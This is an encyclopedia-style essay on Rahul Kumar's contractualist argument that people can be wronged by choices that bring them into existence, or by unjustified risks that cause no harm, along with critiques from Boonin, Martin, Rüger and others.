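# Rahul Kumar on wronging future people and the ethics of imposing risk

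## Future people who owe their existence to our choices, and the theory Kumar applies

Rahul Kumar is a moral philosopher at Queen's University in Canada who writes about what people owe one another, particularly what people alive now owe people who do not yet exist. His Queen's staff page, *Rahul Kumar*, lists a special interest in contractualism, the moral theory of the American philosopher T. M. Scanlon. On this theory, an act is wrong if principles that no one could reasonably reject would forbid it.

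Kumar uses contractualism to argue that we can wrong people who owe their existence to the very choice that wrongs them, and that we can wrong someone by exposing her to an unjustified risk even if no harm follows. To wrong a person, in his sense, is to fail to treat her as she was entitled to be treated, so that she in particular has a complaint. He distinguishes wronging from harming, and much of his argument depends on that distinction. He set out his view of future people in "Who Can Be Wronged?" (2003) and "Wronging Future People" (2009), and turned to risk in "Risking and Wronging" (2015). "Risking Future Generations" (2018) brings the two topics together. In "Rights, Wronging, and the Snares of Non-Identity" (2019), he replies to David Boonin, a philosopher who accepts the conclusion that Kumar wants to avoid.

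### The non-identity problem

That conclusion comes from the non-identity problem. A choice that seems to wrong future people may also cause them to exist, in which case it makes none of them worse off. Derek Parfit, the British philosopher who made the problem famous, distinguished it from the mere fact that the victims live later. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he imagines leaving broken glass in a wood, where it wounds a child a hundred years later. The act harms the child, who would otherwise have walked through the wood unhurt. Parfit also denied that harms matter less the later they occur. If we discounted them at five per cent a year, one death next year would count for more than a billion deaths in 500 years.

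The problem arises when an act also determines who will exist. Each of us grew from a particular egg and sperm. If our parents had conceived a month earlier or later, they would have had a different child.

Boonin's 2014 book on the problem centres on the case of Wilma, which Magnusson (2019) gives in full in *Introduction*. Wilma has decided to have a baby, and her doctor tells her that a child she conceives now will have a serious and irreversible disability, though its life will clearly be worth living. If she first takes a pill once a day for two months, her child will be healthy. The pill has no side effects and her insurance will pay for it. Wilma finds this a bit too inconvenient, throws the pills away and conceives at once. Boonin stipulates that the disability is blindness, and he calls the blind child Pebbles and the sighted child Wilma could have had Rocks. It is natural to think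 that Wilma wrongs her child, even though waiting would not have helped Pebbles, who would never have existed.

Parfit's Risky Policy raises the same puzzle for a whole society. A community must choose between two energy policies, both safe for at least three centuries. The community chooses the one that would make the standard of living somewhat higher over the next century. This policy involves burying nuclear waste where there is no danger of an earthquake for the next few centuries but some danger after that. Many centuries later, an earthquake releases radiation that gives thousands of people an incurable disease. They feel no effects until it kills them at about age 40, and their lives up to then are worth living.

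Here the choice also determines who exists, but less directly. People would lead different lives under the two policies, marrying different partners and having children at different times, and these differences would spread. Parfit thought that after a century or two, nobody living under one policy would also have existed under the other. In his chapter *The Non-Identity Problem*, he asks how many of us would exist if nobody had invented railways and motor cars. The community also differs from Wilma in that it only imposes a risk on other people, whereas she can foresee her child's blindness.

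In both cases the reasoning runs as follows.

1. Had the choice gone the other way, the victim would never have existed.
2. Her life, in spite of the blindness or the early death, is worth living.
3. So the choice does not make her worse off than she would otherwise have been.
4. So the choice does not harm her.
5. So the choice does not wrong her. **This is the step that Kumar denies.**

If we add that an act which wrongs nobody cannot be wrong, it follows that Wilma has done nothing wrong. Boonin accepts this conclusion, while granting that it sounds implausible. Gardner (2019) instead rejects the move from 3 to 4, arguing that a person can suffer a harm without being worse off overall. Kumar holds that whether someone is harmed and whether they are wronged are separate questions, and he does not rest his case on a new account of harm.

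### Parfit's impersonal answer

Parfit accepted the reasoning about the victims' interests and agreed that the Risky Policy makes no one worse off. But the policy causes a catastrophe, which he thought was obviously a bad effect. He concluded that a choice can have bad effects without being bad for anyone.

To explain how, he proposed a principle he called Q. If two outcomes would contain the same number of people, the one in which people have a lower quality of life is worse, whoever they are. Q gives the verdict most people want about Wilma. Boonin stipulates that Rocks would have had a better life than Pebbles, so under Q, conceiving Pebbles makes things go worse, although it is worse for no one.

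Parfit's best support for Q is a case about two medical programmes, only one of which can be funded. One would test pregnant women for a treatable condition, preventing a handicap in 1,000 children a year. The other would test women before conception for an untreatable condition that disappears within two months, and would advise those who have it to delay conceiving. Each year 1,000 couples would then have a healthy child instead of a different child with the same handicap. Cancelling the pregnancy tests would be worse for particular children, while cancelling the preconception tests would be worse for no one. Parfit judged the programmes equally worthwhile, which he called the No-Difference View. He reported that some people he knew rejected this view but more shared it.

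In *Future People, the Non-Identity Problem, and Person-Affecting Principles*, Parfit (2017) compares two women who each have a child that will die at forty. Sarah could not have had a child who would live longer. Clare could have waited two months and had a different child, who would have lived to eighty. Most of us think that Clare acts wrongly and Sarah does not. Yet the two children have the same prospects, and according to Parfit their mothers treat them in the same way. He infers that the objection to Clare's act must come from a fact about the child she did not have. To show instead that the complaint belongs to her actual child, one must find a difference in how the two women treat their children. Kumar looks for it in what each mother owes her child when she deliberates.

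Parfit acknowledged that Q covers only cases in which the number of people stays the same. A long-term energy policy would very likely change the number too. By 2017 he also thought it had been a "bad mistake" to rely on a principle so detached from what is good for people. He now favoured a wide person-affecting principle, under which we assess each outcome by how good or bad it would be for whoever exists in it. On this view, Clare's child benefits from coming into existence, but much less than the other child would have. The objection to Clare therefore still rests on a comparison with someone who never lives. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intergenerational Justice*, many theorists likewise believe that a plausible ethics of future generations must be impersonal at least in part.

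### Why it matters whether anyone is wronged

Even if Parfit can already explain what is bad about the Risky Policy, whether the policy also wrongs the people it kills matters, partly because it affects who may complain. Wasserman (2019), in *Chasing the Elusive Wrongdoing Intuition*, suspects that Wilma does something wrong but cannot decide whether she wrongs Pebbles or commits a "victimless wrong", about which Pebbles has no more standing to complain than anyone else.

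Kumar thinks the distinction also affects how much the future counts against the present. Some claim, for example, that we cannot pursue climate change mitigation vigorously because doing so would hurt the job prospects of people now alive. The usual objection is that this favours the living simply because they are alive, but Kumar points out that the claim has a more respectable defence. We ordinarily think that duties owed to particular persons have a special authority, so that they take priority over our other reasons instead of being weighed against them. Suppose we owe duties of this kind to the living, while our duties regarding the future, however serious, are owed to nobody. Then the interests of the living could come first because of the kind of duty that protects them, without implying that future lives matter less.

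Kumar finds this hard to accept because he thinks our duties to protect people in the further future are as stringent as our duties to one another. If we owe those duties to future people themselves, the duties have the same authority as those we owe to our contemporaries, and the argument for putting the living first no longer has a basis.

This is a reason to hope that we can wrong future people, but it does not show that we can. It also applies to fewer cases than the jobs example suggests, since an interest in having a job does not by itself give someone a claim that others owe them one. The Risky Policy offers only a somewhat higher standard of living, which seems even less like something living people are owed, and a strong impersonal duty might well override it. Kumar's worry is more pressing where protecting the future would mean failing in a duty to someone alive. Parfit's No-Difference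 View does not help resolve that conflict, because he restricted it to beneficence, our general reason to benefit people and protect them from harm. He expressly set aside what we owe people because of promises or gratitude.

### Scanlon's contractualism

Kumar therefore needs a theory of duties owed to persons that explains why those duties have authority and has room for people who do not exist yet. Scanlon's main statement of such a theory is *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). As Martin (2024), in *Navigating Nonidentity*, quotes it, an act is wrong if any set of principles for regulating behaviour "that no one could reasonably reject" would forbid it. We are to imagine that the people judging the principles know the relevant facts, are under no pressure and want terms on which everyone could agree. Scanlon (2025), in *Contractualism and Intuitionism*, says he somewhat regrets the name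 "contractualism", because it suggests that morality rests on some actual or imagined bargain. He has in mind facts about the reasons individuals have for accepting or rejecting principles. A principle can be open to reasonable rejection even if the person with reason to reject it never hears of it.

Scanlon believes these principles have authority because we have good reason to want to live with others on terms we can justify to them, and he does not think there is anything deeper to appeal to. On Kumar's reading, someone who acts on terms she could not justify to another person wrongs that person by ignoring their standing as someone to whom she owes justification.

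To apply the test, we compare rival principles for the same kind of situation and find the strongest objection that any affected individual has to each. We accept a principle if the strongest individual objection to it is weaker than the strongest individual objection to each alternative. Kumar describes this as the principle most acceptable to the person to whom it is least acceptable. Take a principle that requires people to help others in serious need. Those who must help can object to the burden of helping, while those in need can object to a rival principle that lets everyone else do nothing. If going without help is a much heavier burden than helping, we reject the permissive principle. Scanlon calls this form of justification "interactive" because we must compare each person's reasons with everyone else's before we can settle the question. He admits that it tends to produce very demanding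 requirements, and he considers this a problem for the theory.

A principle licenses anyone in a certain kind of situation to act in a certain way, and we cannot know in advance who those people will be. So in this comparison we assess the principle from standpoints rather than from the positions of named people. A standpoint is a general description of a person's situation, such as "employee" or "person living in the further future". Each standpoint has its generic reasons, which are the reasons people typically have because of their situation. Kumar mentions wanting some privacy, security against bodily injury and a say over how others use one's body. If we instead had to discover the actual preferences and temperament of everyone our conduct might affect, we could seldom be confident that we were acting permissibly, and trying to find out would take over our lives. Martin thinks this practical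 difficulty is the main reason Scanlon introduced standpoints, and that they stand in for particular people. Kumar, who also calls them "types", gives them a larger role.

Scanlon also restricts what can count as an objection in two ways, which Parfit called the individualist and impersonalist restrictions. The first rules out adding up the complaints of different people. The thousands of deaths in the Risky Policy therefore do not combine into one objection, and the case against the policy has to be strong enough from the standpoint of a single person who faces death at 40. The second rules out appeals to impersonal value, such as the intrinsic value of a landscape or the total value of a state of affairs.

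The ban on impersonal value prevents contractualists from appealing to Q when they reject principles. They cannot reject a principle permitting Wilma's choice on the ground that the world would contain a better life if she waited. They could still accept Q as part of another area of morality, since, as Parfit observes, Scanlon does not claim to cover all of it. But our duties about the future would then rest on impersonal value again, and Kumar fears that they would be outweighed.

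At first sight, the Risky Policy passes the contractualist comparison. People living now have reason to favour a principle that permits it, because it makes their lives somewhat better. The people who die at 40 would not exist under a principle that forbids it, and their lives are worth living, so it is hard to see, as Kumar himself says, what they could object to. Scanlon counts everyone who will actually exist among those we can wrong, so they are not excluded because they do not exist yet. In a later reply to critics, which Martin quotes, Scanlon suggested that what matters is the reasons any individual would have in their position, and that people living under very bad conditions might have an objection even though they owe their existence to the policy that caused those conditions. He added that he did not have "a worked-out view of the matter", which Kumar tries to provide with his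 account of types.

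## How someone can be wronged without being made worse off

In "Who Can Be Wronged?", Kumar thinks that people who say someone has wronged them are complaining that the other person did not treat them as they could legitimately expect. The non-identity argument depends on the assumption that they must be complaining about some bad effect on their lives. To assess the complaint as Kumar understands it, we look at what the other person did and what he considered when deciding to do it, and we do not have to show that anyone ended up worse off.

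In *Contractualism and Intergenerational Justice*, Cormack (2019) recounts one of Kumar's examples. A drunk driver swerves along the street while you are out for an evening walk. He misses you and is gone so quickly that you feel no distress. He has still wronged you, because you were entitled to expect him not to endanger you for no good reason.

Kumar bases such expectations on a view of persons as able to recognise reasons, reflect on them and decide which to act on. People with these abilities can expect other people to take some considerations seriously and disregard others. We can therefore wrong someone through our attitudes and intentions, whatever the consequences.

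An act can wrong someone even if he turns out to benefit from it. James Woodward, who defended a rights-based answer to the non-identity problem in 1986, imagined an airline that refuses to sell Smith a ticket because he is black. The plane then crashes, killing everyone on board. The refusal saved Smith's life, but the airline still wronged him.

These examples count against the claim that we can wrong people only by making them worse off, but they do not settle whether Wilma wronged Pebbles. The driver and the airline could have treated the same people better, by staying at home or by selling Smith a ticket, but Wilma could not have treated Pebbles better, because if she had waited, Pebbles would never have existed. Kumar also accepts that to wrong a person is to do something to *her*, so he has to explain why Pebbles in particular has a complaint, and not just why Wilma acted badly.

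### Types of person

Kumar's explanation is that what we owe someone depends on the type of person she is in relation to us, not on which token person she is.

1. Moral principles set out what a person in one type of situation owes to a person in another.
2. We justify these principles by the generic reasons that people in those situations have.
3. Anyone who fits the description in a principle is entitled to the treatment it requires.
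4. So an agent who breaks the principle wrongs the particular person who fits the description.

In 2003 he illustrated this with the principle that people responsible for the welfare of a child or other dependant must not let her suffer a serious harm or disability that they could have prevented without a substantial burden or cost to themselves or others. Wilma has decided to have a child and so is responsible for its welfare. In Boonin's case blindness counts as a serious disability, and taking the pills is not a substantial burden, so Wilma breaks the principle by conceiving at once. She wrongs Pebbles, because Pebbles is the child whose welfare she is responsible for, while Rocks never exists and has no complaint.

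Whether Wilma has broken the principle depends on what "child" means in it. If it means Pebbles in particular, Wilma has not broken it, because she could have prevented Pebbles's blindness only by not having Pebbles. She has broken it only if "child" means whichever child she is going to have.

Kumar defends this reading by comparing moral principles to a legal system. According to Martin, Kumar's example is employment. We can work out what employers and employees owe each other from the interests people typically have in those roles, without knowing who will fill them. When a particular employee complains, she has to show that the descriptions fit her and her employer. In "Wronging Future People" (2009), Kumar concludes more generally that a person's token identity is "irrelevant for fixing what it is she is owed".

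Hurley and Weinberg, in *Whose Problem Is Non-Identity?*, also conclude that people can be victims of wrongdoing in these cases, but by a different argument. They argue that non-identity is a problem for theories on which all our reasons are reasons to bring about better outcomes. A theory that recognises demands people can make on one another can hold that someone was wronged without finding an outcome that is worse for them.

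### A right to due weight

In "Rights, Wronging, and the Snares of Non-Identity", Kumar restates his view in terms of rights. Boonin had argued that if Pebbles has a right not to be born blind, a woman who can have only blind children violates someone's rights whenever she has a child. Kumar finds this implication even less plausible than the claim that Wilma does nothing wrong. He also agrees with Boonin that such a right would not benefit Pebbles, since Wilma could have respected it only by never conceiving her. He concludes that Pebbles has no right to be born sighted.

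Kumar thinks the mistake is to treat a right as an entitlement to a certain state of affairs. Suppose I promise to drive you to a doctor's appointment and we arrive late. I have violated your right if I did not bother to allow for traffic, but not if we are just as late because another driver ran a red light and hit my car. You were entitled to have me plan my day around getting you there and make a reasonable effort to stick to the plan.

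Similarly, Wilma's child has a right that Wilma give due weight to her future child's interests in deciding when to conceive. Wilma violates this right because she knows that her child will be blind if she conceives now and has an easy alternative.

Boonin (2019), in *Solving the Non-Identity Problem*, describes a woman called Betty, who knows that any child she conceives will be incurably blind. She has a son, Bamm-Bamm. Kumar's account implies that she does not wrong him, because however much weight she gave to her child's interest in sight, it could not have led her to conceive at a different time. This is an advantage over Gardner's account of harm, which implies, as Boonin points out, that Betty harms Bamm-Bamm for the same reason that Wilma harms Pebbles.

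Kumar describes the duty as one that a woman has once she has decided to have a child. It governs how she goes about having the child, so it does not address Betty's option of having no child. If any child she had would lead a miserable life, we would need another duty to explain why she should not have one.

Kumar applies the same idea to the Risky Policy. Woodward had proposed that the people the policy kills have a right not to be knowingly killed or put at substantial risk without a weighty justification. Boonin replied that a simple right not to be killed is too strong, because people who set highway safety standards know that some drivers will die but do not violate those drivers' rights by setting them. A right not to be *unjustifiably* killed is too weak, because we would have to know whether the policy was justified before we could tell whether it violated the right. Kumar instead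 proposes that people have a right to have policymakers give their vital interests appropriate weight when deciding what risks to impose on them.

This helps explain why the highway deaths need not violate anyone's rights, but "appropriate weight" is no more informative than "unjustifiably" until we know what weight is appropriate. Kumar uses contractualism to determine that. Because the victims will not exist unless the policy goes ahead, we then need to know whose interests the contractualist comparison should include.

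### "Her child", whoever that is

Kumar answers that Wilma must consider the interests of a child described only in general terms. Philosophers call this the *de dicto* reading of "Wilma's child", as opposed to the *de re* reading. The sentence "Wilma wants to marry the tallest man in Bedrock" can be read either way. On the *de re* reading, she wants to marry a particular man, who happens to be the tallest. On the *de dicto* reading, she wants to marry whoever turns out to be the tallest.

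Caspar Hare had already used this distinction to argue that Wilma acts wrongly. In his example, Tess introduces safety regulations that make injuries in car accidents less severe but also change who has accidents. Jill suffers a minor injury. Without the regulations, she would have been unhurt and Jack would have been injured more seriously. Tess has made things worse for Jill, but she has done her job, because her duty is to accident victims, whoever they turn out to be. Hare thinks Wilma has a similar duty to her child, whoever that turns out to be, and that she makes "her child" worse off in this sense.

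Boonin objects that Hare's explanation of Tess's duty would also apply to a doctor choosing patients for a new practice. The doctor has special duties to her patients, and her choice determines who they will be. By Hare's reasoning, she should pick healthy people so that "her patients" do as well as possible. Boonin thinks Tess has her duty because she agreed to it when she took the job, and Wilma never agreed to such a duty.

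Kumar has a better reply to the doctor example than Hare does, since he requires a principle to survive the objections of everyone it affects. Sick people whom the doctor turns away would have a strong objection to a principle that required her to choose the healthy. Kumar also differs from Hare about who has a complaint. As Martin notes, Hare does not claim that Wilma wrongs the particular child she has. Kumar does claim this, but without claiming that "her child" is worse off.

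To explain how someone can be wronged without being made worse off, Kumar adapts the wide person-affecting principle that Parfit came to favour. Parfit contrasted it with narrow principles, on which we could object to Wilma's choice only if it were worse for some particular person. He applied the wide principle to outcomes, each considered on its own, while Kumar applies it to choices. On his version, Wilma's child is entitled to choices that show concern for what will be intrinsically good for her child, and nobody has to show that Pebbles would have been better off under a different choice.

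This may not be enough to condemn Wilma. Pebbles's life, considered on its own, is good for her. Wilma's choice looks bad because she could easily have had a sighted child instead, and Kumar himself says that she violates the right only because she had an adequate alternative. So a comparison between the two children still affects what Wilma ought to do, even if it is not part of Pebbles's complaint.

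### Boonin's question about who holds the right

Boonin thinks Kumar's position depends on an ambiguity in the phrase "Wilma's child", which he illustrates with passports. If Wilma is an American citizen, we can say before she conceives that her child has a right to an American passport. Normally we would mean that whichever child she has will have this right. If we understand the right Kumar appeals to in the same way, Pebbles has a right that Wilma give due weight to Pebbles's interests. But Wilma has not neglected those interests, since she made things as good for Pebbles as she could.

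Alternatively, "Wilma's child" might refer to a position that either Pebbles or Rocks could fill. Wilma filled that position with a child who is less well off than the other would have been. But a position has no feelings, preferences or interests, so it cannot have a right to a passport or to anything else.

Kumar might combine these answers and say that Pebbles, the actual child, has a right concerning how Wilma treats "her child" considered as a position. Boonin calls this ad hoc because he sees no reason why Pebbles should have a right concerning how Wilma treats something other than Pebbles herself.

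Kumar tried to show that rights generally depend on relationships and not on facts about particular people. His example is Bob, who would be happy for strangers to read his e-mail. Sue, a stranger, still violates his right to privacy if she reads it without his permission, because the right protects interests that strangers typically have. Boonin accepts that this might explain how Pebbles has rights simply because she is Wilma's daughter. But Bob's right is about his own e-mail. If Sue reads another stranger's e-mail, she does not violate Bob's rights, even though both are strangers to her.

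Kumar can answer part of this. Bob has no complaint about the other stranger's e-mail because Sue did not do anything to Bob. Pebbles, however, is involved in how Wilma treated "her child" because she is the only person who fits that description. Kumar says this is how she can identify herself as the person Wilma wronged. But the example of Bob does not fully support his view. Even if Bob does not mind, his right gives him control over who reads his e-mail, and Sue could have respected that control. Wilma could not have done anything for Pebbles by respecting the right that Kumar says Pebbles has.

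### Martin's question about whose reasons count

Martin raises a similar difficulty within contractualism itself. A reason to object to a principle has to belong to somebody and rest on some fact. She argues that Kumar's appeal to types could concern either who has the reason or what fact it rests on. He might mean that the type itself has the reason, or that a token person has a reason because of how a principle affects her type.

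Martin rejects the idea that types have reasons. For Scanlon, a reason is always a reason for a person. If we discover that a particular employee's reasons are very different from those we ascribed to employees in general, Martin thinks we should go by that employee's reasons. Fitting the description in a statute may be enough in law, but contractualism is supposed to tell us what we owe to persons, and on this reading it would tell us what we owe to types.

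The other reading keeps the token person as the one who objects. Martin applies it to Parfit's Depletion case, in which a community uses up resources for a slightly better life over the next two centuries and leaves people much worse off for many centuries afterwards. One of those later people might object that the policy is worse for people of her type, even though it is not worse for her. Martin calls this a type-based reason and doubts that contractualists can allow it, because Scanlon says that a person must object to a principle "on his or her own behalf".

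She argues for this with a case called Medical Program. You have to choose between two treatments for a rare and painful disease. Treatment A works better than treatment B but costs much more, leaving less money for other health care. Because of their medical characteristics, the patients who could receive A are different people from those who could receive B. From the standpoint of a "future patient", there is an objection to B, since a future patient would do better under A. But this standpoint hides the strong interest that a patient who can be treated only with B has in your choosing B.

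Martin proposes using narrower standpoints, such as "sick person who would be treated only in the B program" and "person who would benefit from the money". A description must be narrow enough that the token person really has the reasons we ascribe to her type. For someone living after Depletion, it should include the fact that she would not have existed otherwise and so is no worse off, which removes the type-based objection. Martin warns that without some such limit, we could choose standpoints to produce whatever verdict we already wanted.

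The case is less damaging to Kumar than it first appears. We have to distinguish the two groups of patients because both exist and choosing A would leave some of them without treatment. If Wilma waits, nobody misses out in that way. Martin herself agrees that future people should not be able to object to a principle on the ground that it would prevent them from existing. So the broad standpoint "Wilma's child" does not hide a competing claim as "future patient" does. But using it still gives Pebbles a complaint about being worse off when she is not, and Kumar needs a reason for using it that does not depend on the verdict he wants.

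### Complaints that make no comparison

Martin's argument against type-based reasons addresses comparative objections, which are based on how much worse a principle is for someone than the alternatives. She sets non-comparative objections aside as a separate view. But in "Risking Future Generations" (2018), Kumar indicates that future people's objections are non-comparative, and his 2019 paper expressly avoids claims about what is better or worse for the child. Her criticism therefore does not apply to the version of his view that he came to favour.

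Martin (2024), in *Moralischer Kontraktualismus und das Nichtidentitätsproblem*, a companion paper in German, discusses non-comparative objections. On this approach, we ask what the people who would live under Depletion could say against it, considering only what it does to them. We ask the same about conservation and the people who would live under it, and then compare the strength of the objections. R. Jay Wallace, whose version she discusses most fully, thinks people can object if they lack things that everyone needs to flourish, such as food, shelter and basic education, even if they would not otherwise have existed.

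Martin objects that the people in Depletion have lives worth living. If the good in a person's life can never make up for the bad, almost any future person could object to our creating her, since every life contains something bad. If it can, people with worthwhile lives have no objection based on their well-being. Wallace takes a middle position, that the good in someone's life cannot make up for the lack of certain basic things. Martin replies that this overrides the person's own perspective, from which the good outweighs the bad. Wallace's position may also assume the entitlements that contractualism is supposed to establish.

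She adds that a demanding list of basic interests would imply that parents who live in poverty or wartime, or who can have only a disabled child, would need to justify having a child even if the child will be very happy. It would be odd to reply that the parents' wish for a child outweighs the child's objection if all the good in the child's own life could not. She concludes that non-comparative objections based on well-being are convincing only when a person's life is bad for her overall. She leaves open whether future people could object on other grounds, such as unfairness.

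An objection based on Kumar's right to due weight is not simply about well-being, so this conclusion does not rule it out. Pebbles complains about how Wilma made her decision, and Bamm-Bamm cannot make the same complaint about Betty, although he is just as blind. Kumar's view therefore avoids the implausible result about parents who can have only a disabled child. But Wilma differs from Betty in that she could have had a sighted child, who would not have been Pebbles. This may show that Wilma cared too little about what her child's life would be like. It is harder to see how it shows that she failed Pebbles, since concern for Pebbles's own interests would have given her no reason to wait.

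## How someone can be wronged by a risk

Kumar's account of risk starts with people who already exist, so the non-identity problem does not arise yet. Suppose you are helping your young child learn to ride a bicycle. A driver speeds down the street and is gone before either of you realizes what is happening. Neither of you is hurt, but Kumar thinks the driver has wronged you both, just as the drunk driver in his earlier example wrongs the walker he misses.

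Kumar explained why in "Risking and Wronging" and summarised the argument in 2018. A principle that allowed this driver to speed would always allow anyone in her situation to speed, so we have to assess it from the standpoints of drivers and bystanders in general.

Kumar concludes that we should assess principles ex ante, by people's prospects before the outcome is known. The force of an objection to a principle depends on how strong a reason people have to avoid the bad event, discounted by how unlikely it is. The likelihood that matters is that of the event happening to someone who fits the standpoint, rather than to you or your child in particular. The mere possibility that a permission will lead to someone's death is not grounds for rejecting it. We then compare the bystander's discounted objection with the driver's reasons for wanting to drive that way. Getting home a few minutes sooner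 is a weak reason for creating a serious risk of injury, so we reject a principle that permits reckless driving. We can still accept one that permits careful driving, even though careful drivers sometimes kill people.

On this account, someone wrongs you if she exposes you to a higher risk than an acceptable principle allows. Kumar therefore sees no sharp line between imposing a risk of harm and causing harm. A reckless driver who narrowly misses your child has still wronged the child. If she had hit the child, she would have wronged the child by the same reckless driving, and the injury would have affected what she owed in redress. This is hard to accept, because parents whose child has died seem to have a more serious complaint than parents whose child had a narrow escape. Kumar can say that the driver owes the bereaved parents far more, but it is less clear how he could say she has wronged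 them more.

### Judging by prospects or by outcomes

Contractualists cannot treat risk as a special case. Fried (2015) points out in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?* that nothing we do in the real world is certain beforehand to harm anyone. Even someone who aims a gun at your head and pulls the trigger may have forgotten to load it.

The main alternative to Kumar's approach is to judge principles ex post, by how people actually fare. We can often do this in advance. If we know that a principle will leave somebody dead, we can give that person's objection full weight without knowing who it will be.

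To illustrate the difference, suppose a million people will each lose a leg unless the government runs a medical programme. The programme will save every leg but kill one of the million, and nobody can find out in advance who it will be. Let a life in full health have a value of 10, a life with one leg 8, and death 0.

- **Ex post**, one person ends up with 0 and would have had 8 without the programme. Nobody on the other side stands to lose more than 2. Since contractualists do not add up the complaints of different people, the programme is forbidden.
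- **Ex ante**, each person can expect 8 without the programme. With it, she has a 999,999 in a million chance of 10, which gives an expected value of 9.99999. Everyone's prospects are better with the programme, so it is allowed.

Now suppose the doctors know that the programme will kill Maria. Her prospects are 0 with it and 8 without it, and her objection can't be discounted because her death is certain. Both approaches forbid the programme.

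Johann Frick, a leading defender of the ex ante view, argues for it using a similar case, which Rüger (2018) describes in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*. A virus will kill a child unless we vaccinate her. One vaccine will certainly save her but leave her with a paralysed leg. Another gives her a 99.9 per cent chance of escaping unharmed and a 0.1 per cent chance of dying. If we cared only about her interests, we would choose the second. If another child were in the same position, we would choose the same for him, since helping one child takes nothing from the other. We can keep adding children until there are a million, of whom we expect about a thousand to die if we use the riskier vaccine. That vaccine is still in each child's interest, but ex post contractualists must say that using it has become wrong.

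Steuwer (2021), in *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk*, adds that the ex post verdict can depend on who makes the decision. In one example, a pollutant will make each of 40 million Californians lose a little finger. Releasing a chemical would prevent this, but would give each person an independent one in 40 million risk of death. If the state releases it, there is a 63 per cent chance that somebody will die, which may be enough to forbid the release. In Santa Barbara County, with 450,000 people, the chance is just over one per cent, so the county might be allowed to release it. If every county did the same, everyone in California would face the same risk that the state may be forbidden to impose.

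The ex post view could also forbid much of ordinary life. With enough flights, falling debris will eventually injure somebody on the ground, and a severe injury is worse for that person than going without air travel would be for any passenger. Aaron James, who favours an ex ante approach, says that on the ex post view "complaints of death will always carry the day". Kumar thinks there must be some acceptable way of permitting flying, because people have good reasons to want the opportunities it gives them.

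Scanlon took the ex post view in *What We Owe to Each Other*. He changed his mind in *Reply to Zofia Stemplowska* (2013) and credited an earlier version of Frick's article, as Rüger notes.

Scanlon's 2025 paper may make the ex post view less restrictive. He now thinks it was a mistake to compare each person's objection with only the strongest single reason on the other side. Someone deciding whether to reject a principle should consider everyone's reasons, and the reasons against rejecting it can add up. This explains why a person stranded alone on a rock cannot reasonably reject a principle that requires a rescuer to save five people on another rock. One of the five has a reason that counterbalances his, which leaves four more reasons against rejecting the principle. He still cannot add other people's reasons to his own objection.

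Scanlon does not apply this to risk, and he has no general account of how many smaller burdens would counterbalance a death. But if a million lost legs are enough, ex post contractualists can permit the medical programme, and perhaps air travel too. Kumar could then no longer rely so heavily on the objection that judging by outcomes forbids too much.

### Victims nobody can identify

Critics of the ex ante view object that it treats people differently depending on whether we know who will suffer. Rüger imagines a villain who holds 26 hostages in separate glass boxes, one made of ordinary glass and 25 of extra-heavy glass. You must choose whether he shoots at the ordinary box, killing the person inside, or at all the others. The heavy glass would deflect the bullets, but the debris would disfigure those 25 hostages, leaving each with a well-being of 9.5 out of 10. If you can see that Zeta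 is in the ordinary box, under contractualism you should save her, because she would lose far more than any of the others.

Now suppose the boxes are opaque, and neither you nor the hostages know who is in which box. Each hostage has a one in 26 chance of being in the ordinary box. Her expected well-being is about 9.62 if the villain shoots at that box and 9.52 if he shoots at the others. On the ex ante view, you should therefore let him kill the person in the ordinary box. Rüger sees no reason why the opaque boxes should matter.

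He also argues that the ex ante view brings back the adding up across people that contractualists wanted to avoid. In the hostage case, everyone is equally likely to be in each position, so each person's expected well-being is the total divided by the number of people. Choosing the best prospects for each hostage therefore means choosing the greatest total well-being, and 25 small losses outweigh a death.

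Kumar's version does not clearly avoid this result. He asks how likely an event is for someone at a given standpoint, but "hostage" and "hostage in the ordinary box" both describe a person's situation. Under the first description the risk of death is one in 26, and under the second death is certain. Kumar wants us to be able to assess our conduct using information we can reasonably be expected to have. That explains why we need not know the victim's name, but we do know that somebody is in the ordinary box.

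Otsuka (2015), in *Risking life and limb*, supports the objection with a sequence of cases, which Steuwer describes. A comet carries a pathogen that will kill millions of people unless it is stopped. If it is stopped one way, Bob Johnson, who lives in Florida, will lose a leg. The alternative exposes 40 million Californians to a danger that differs from case to case.

- In **Dust**, a cloud will kill the one Californian who has a certain genetic predisposition. Nobody knows who it is.
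- In **Wheel**, a giant roulette wheel will select one Californian to die by a genuinely random process.
- In **Guns**, a separate gun points at each Californian, and each has an independent one in 40 million chance of firing.

If we discount each Californian's objection by her one-in-40-million chance of dying, Bob should keep his leg in all three cases. Otsuka thinks that Bob should lose it in Dust and Wheel, because we know that somebody in California will die if he keeps it.

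Steuwer agrees about Dust but not about Wheel. In Dust, "the Californian with the genetic predisposition" already refers to a particular person, who is certain to die if we release the cloud. We owe her a justification even though we cannot identify her. In Wheel, nobody is certain to die until the wheel has spun, and "the Californian who will die" could turn out to be anyone. Steuwer calls the victim of the cloud doomed and the victim of the wheel luckless. He proposes that contractualists discount objections by the objective chance of harm, so our ignorance of who is doomed does not weaken that person's complaint.

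He supports this with a story, possibly not authentic, about an Allied air base in the Second World War. Pilots had a one in four chance of surviving their missions. Under an alternative plan, half of them would have flown with more bombs and too little fuel to return, while the other half stayed behind. This would have doubled the share who survived, but the base rejected it. Steuwer thinks the best explanation is that the plan doomed some of the pilots. Choosing them by lot would not have helped, because the commanders would still have had to justify their order to the selected pilots.

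Guns is harder for ex post contractualists. One death is expected, as in Wheel, but there is a 37 per cent chance that nobody will die. They might discount the worst-off person's objection by the chance that no one is harmed. In Steuwer's next case, Gas, a gas has a one in 40 million chance of killing every Californian. One death is still expected, but even the worst-off person has only a tiny chance of dying, so her discounted objection is weaker than Bob's. Ex post contractualists must either add up the Californians' objections or deny that we should treat cases alike when they have the same expected number of deaths.

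Zameska (2025), in *Why Contractualism Cannot Accept Equal Treatment for Equal Statistical Loss*, recommends that contractualists stop treating risks alike just because the expected losses are equal. Suppose you must either fire a six-chamber revolver, loaded with one bullet, once at someone or destroy a box that has a one in six chance of containing a person. The expected number of deaths is the same. But you certainly owe the person facing the revolver a justification, whereas there may be nobody in the box to owe one to, so Zameska concludes that you should destroy the box. The argument seems to give the same answer if the box might contain a hundred people, which is very hard to believe. Zameska attributes this result to contractualism's general resistance to adding up different people's complaints.

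### What we owe the victims of permissible risks

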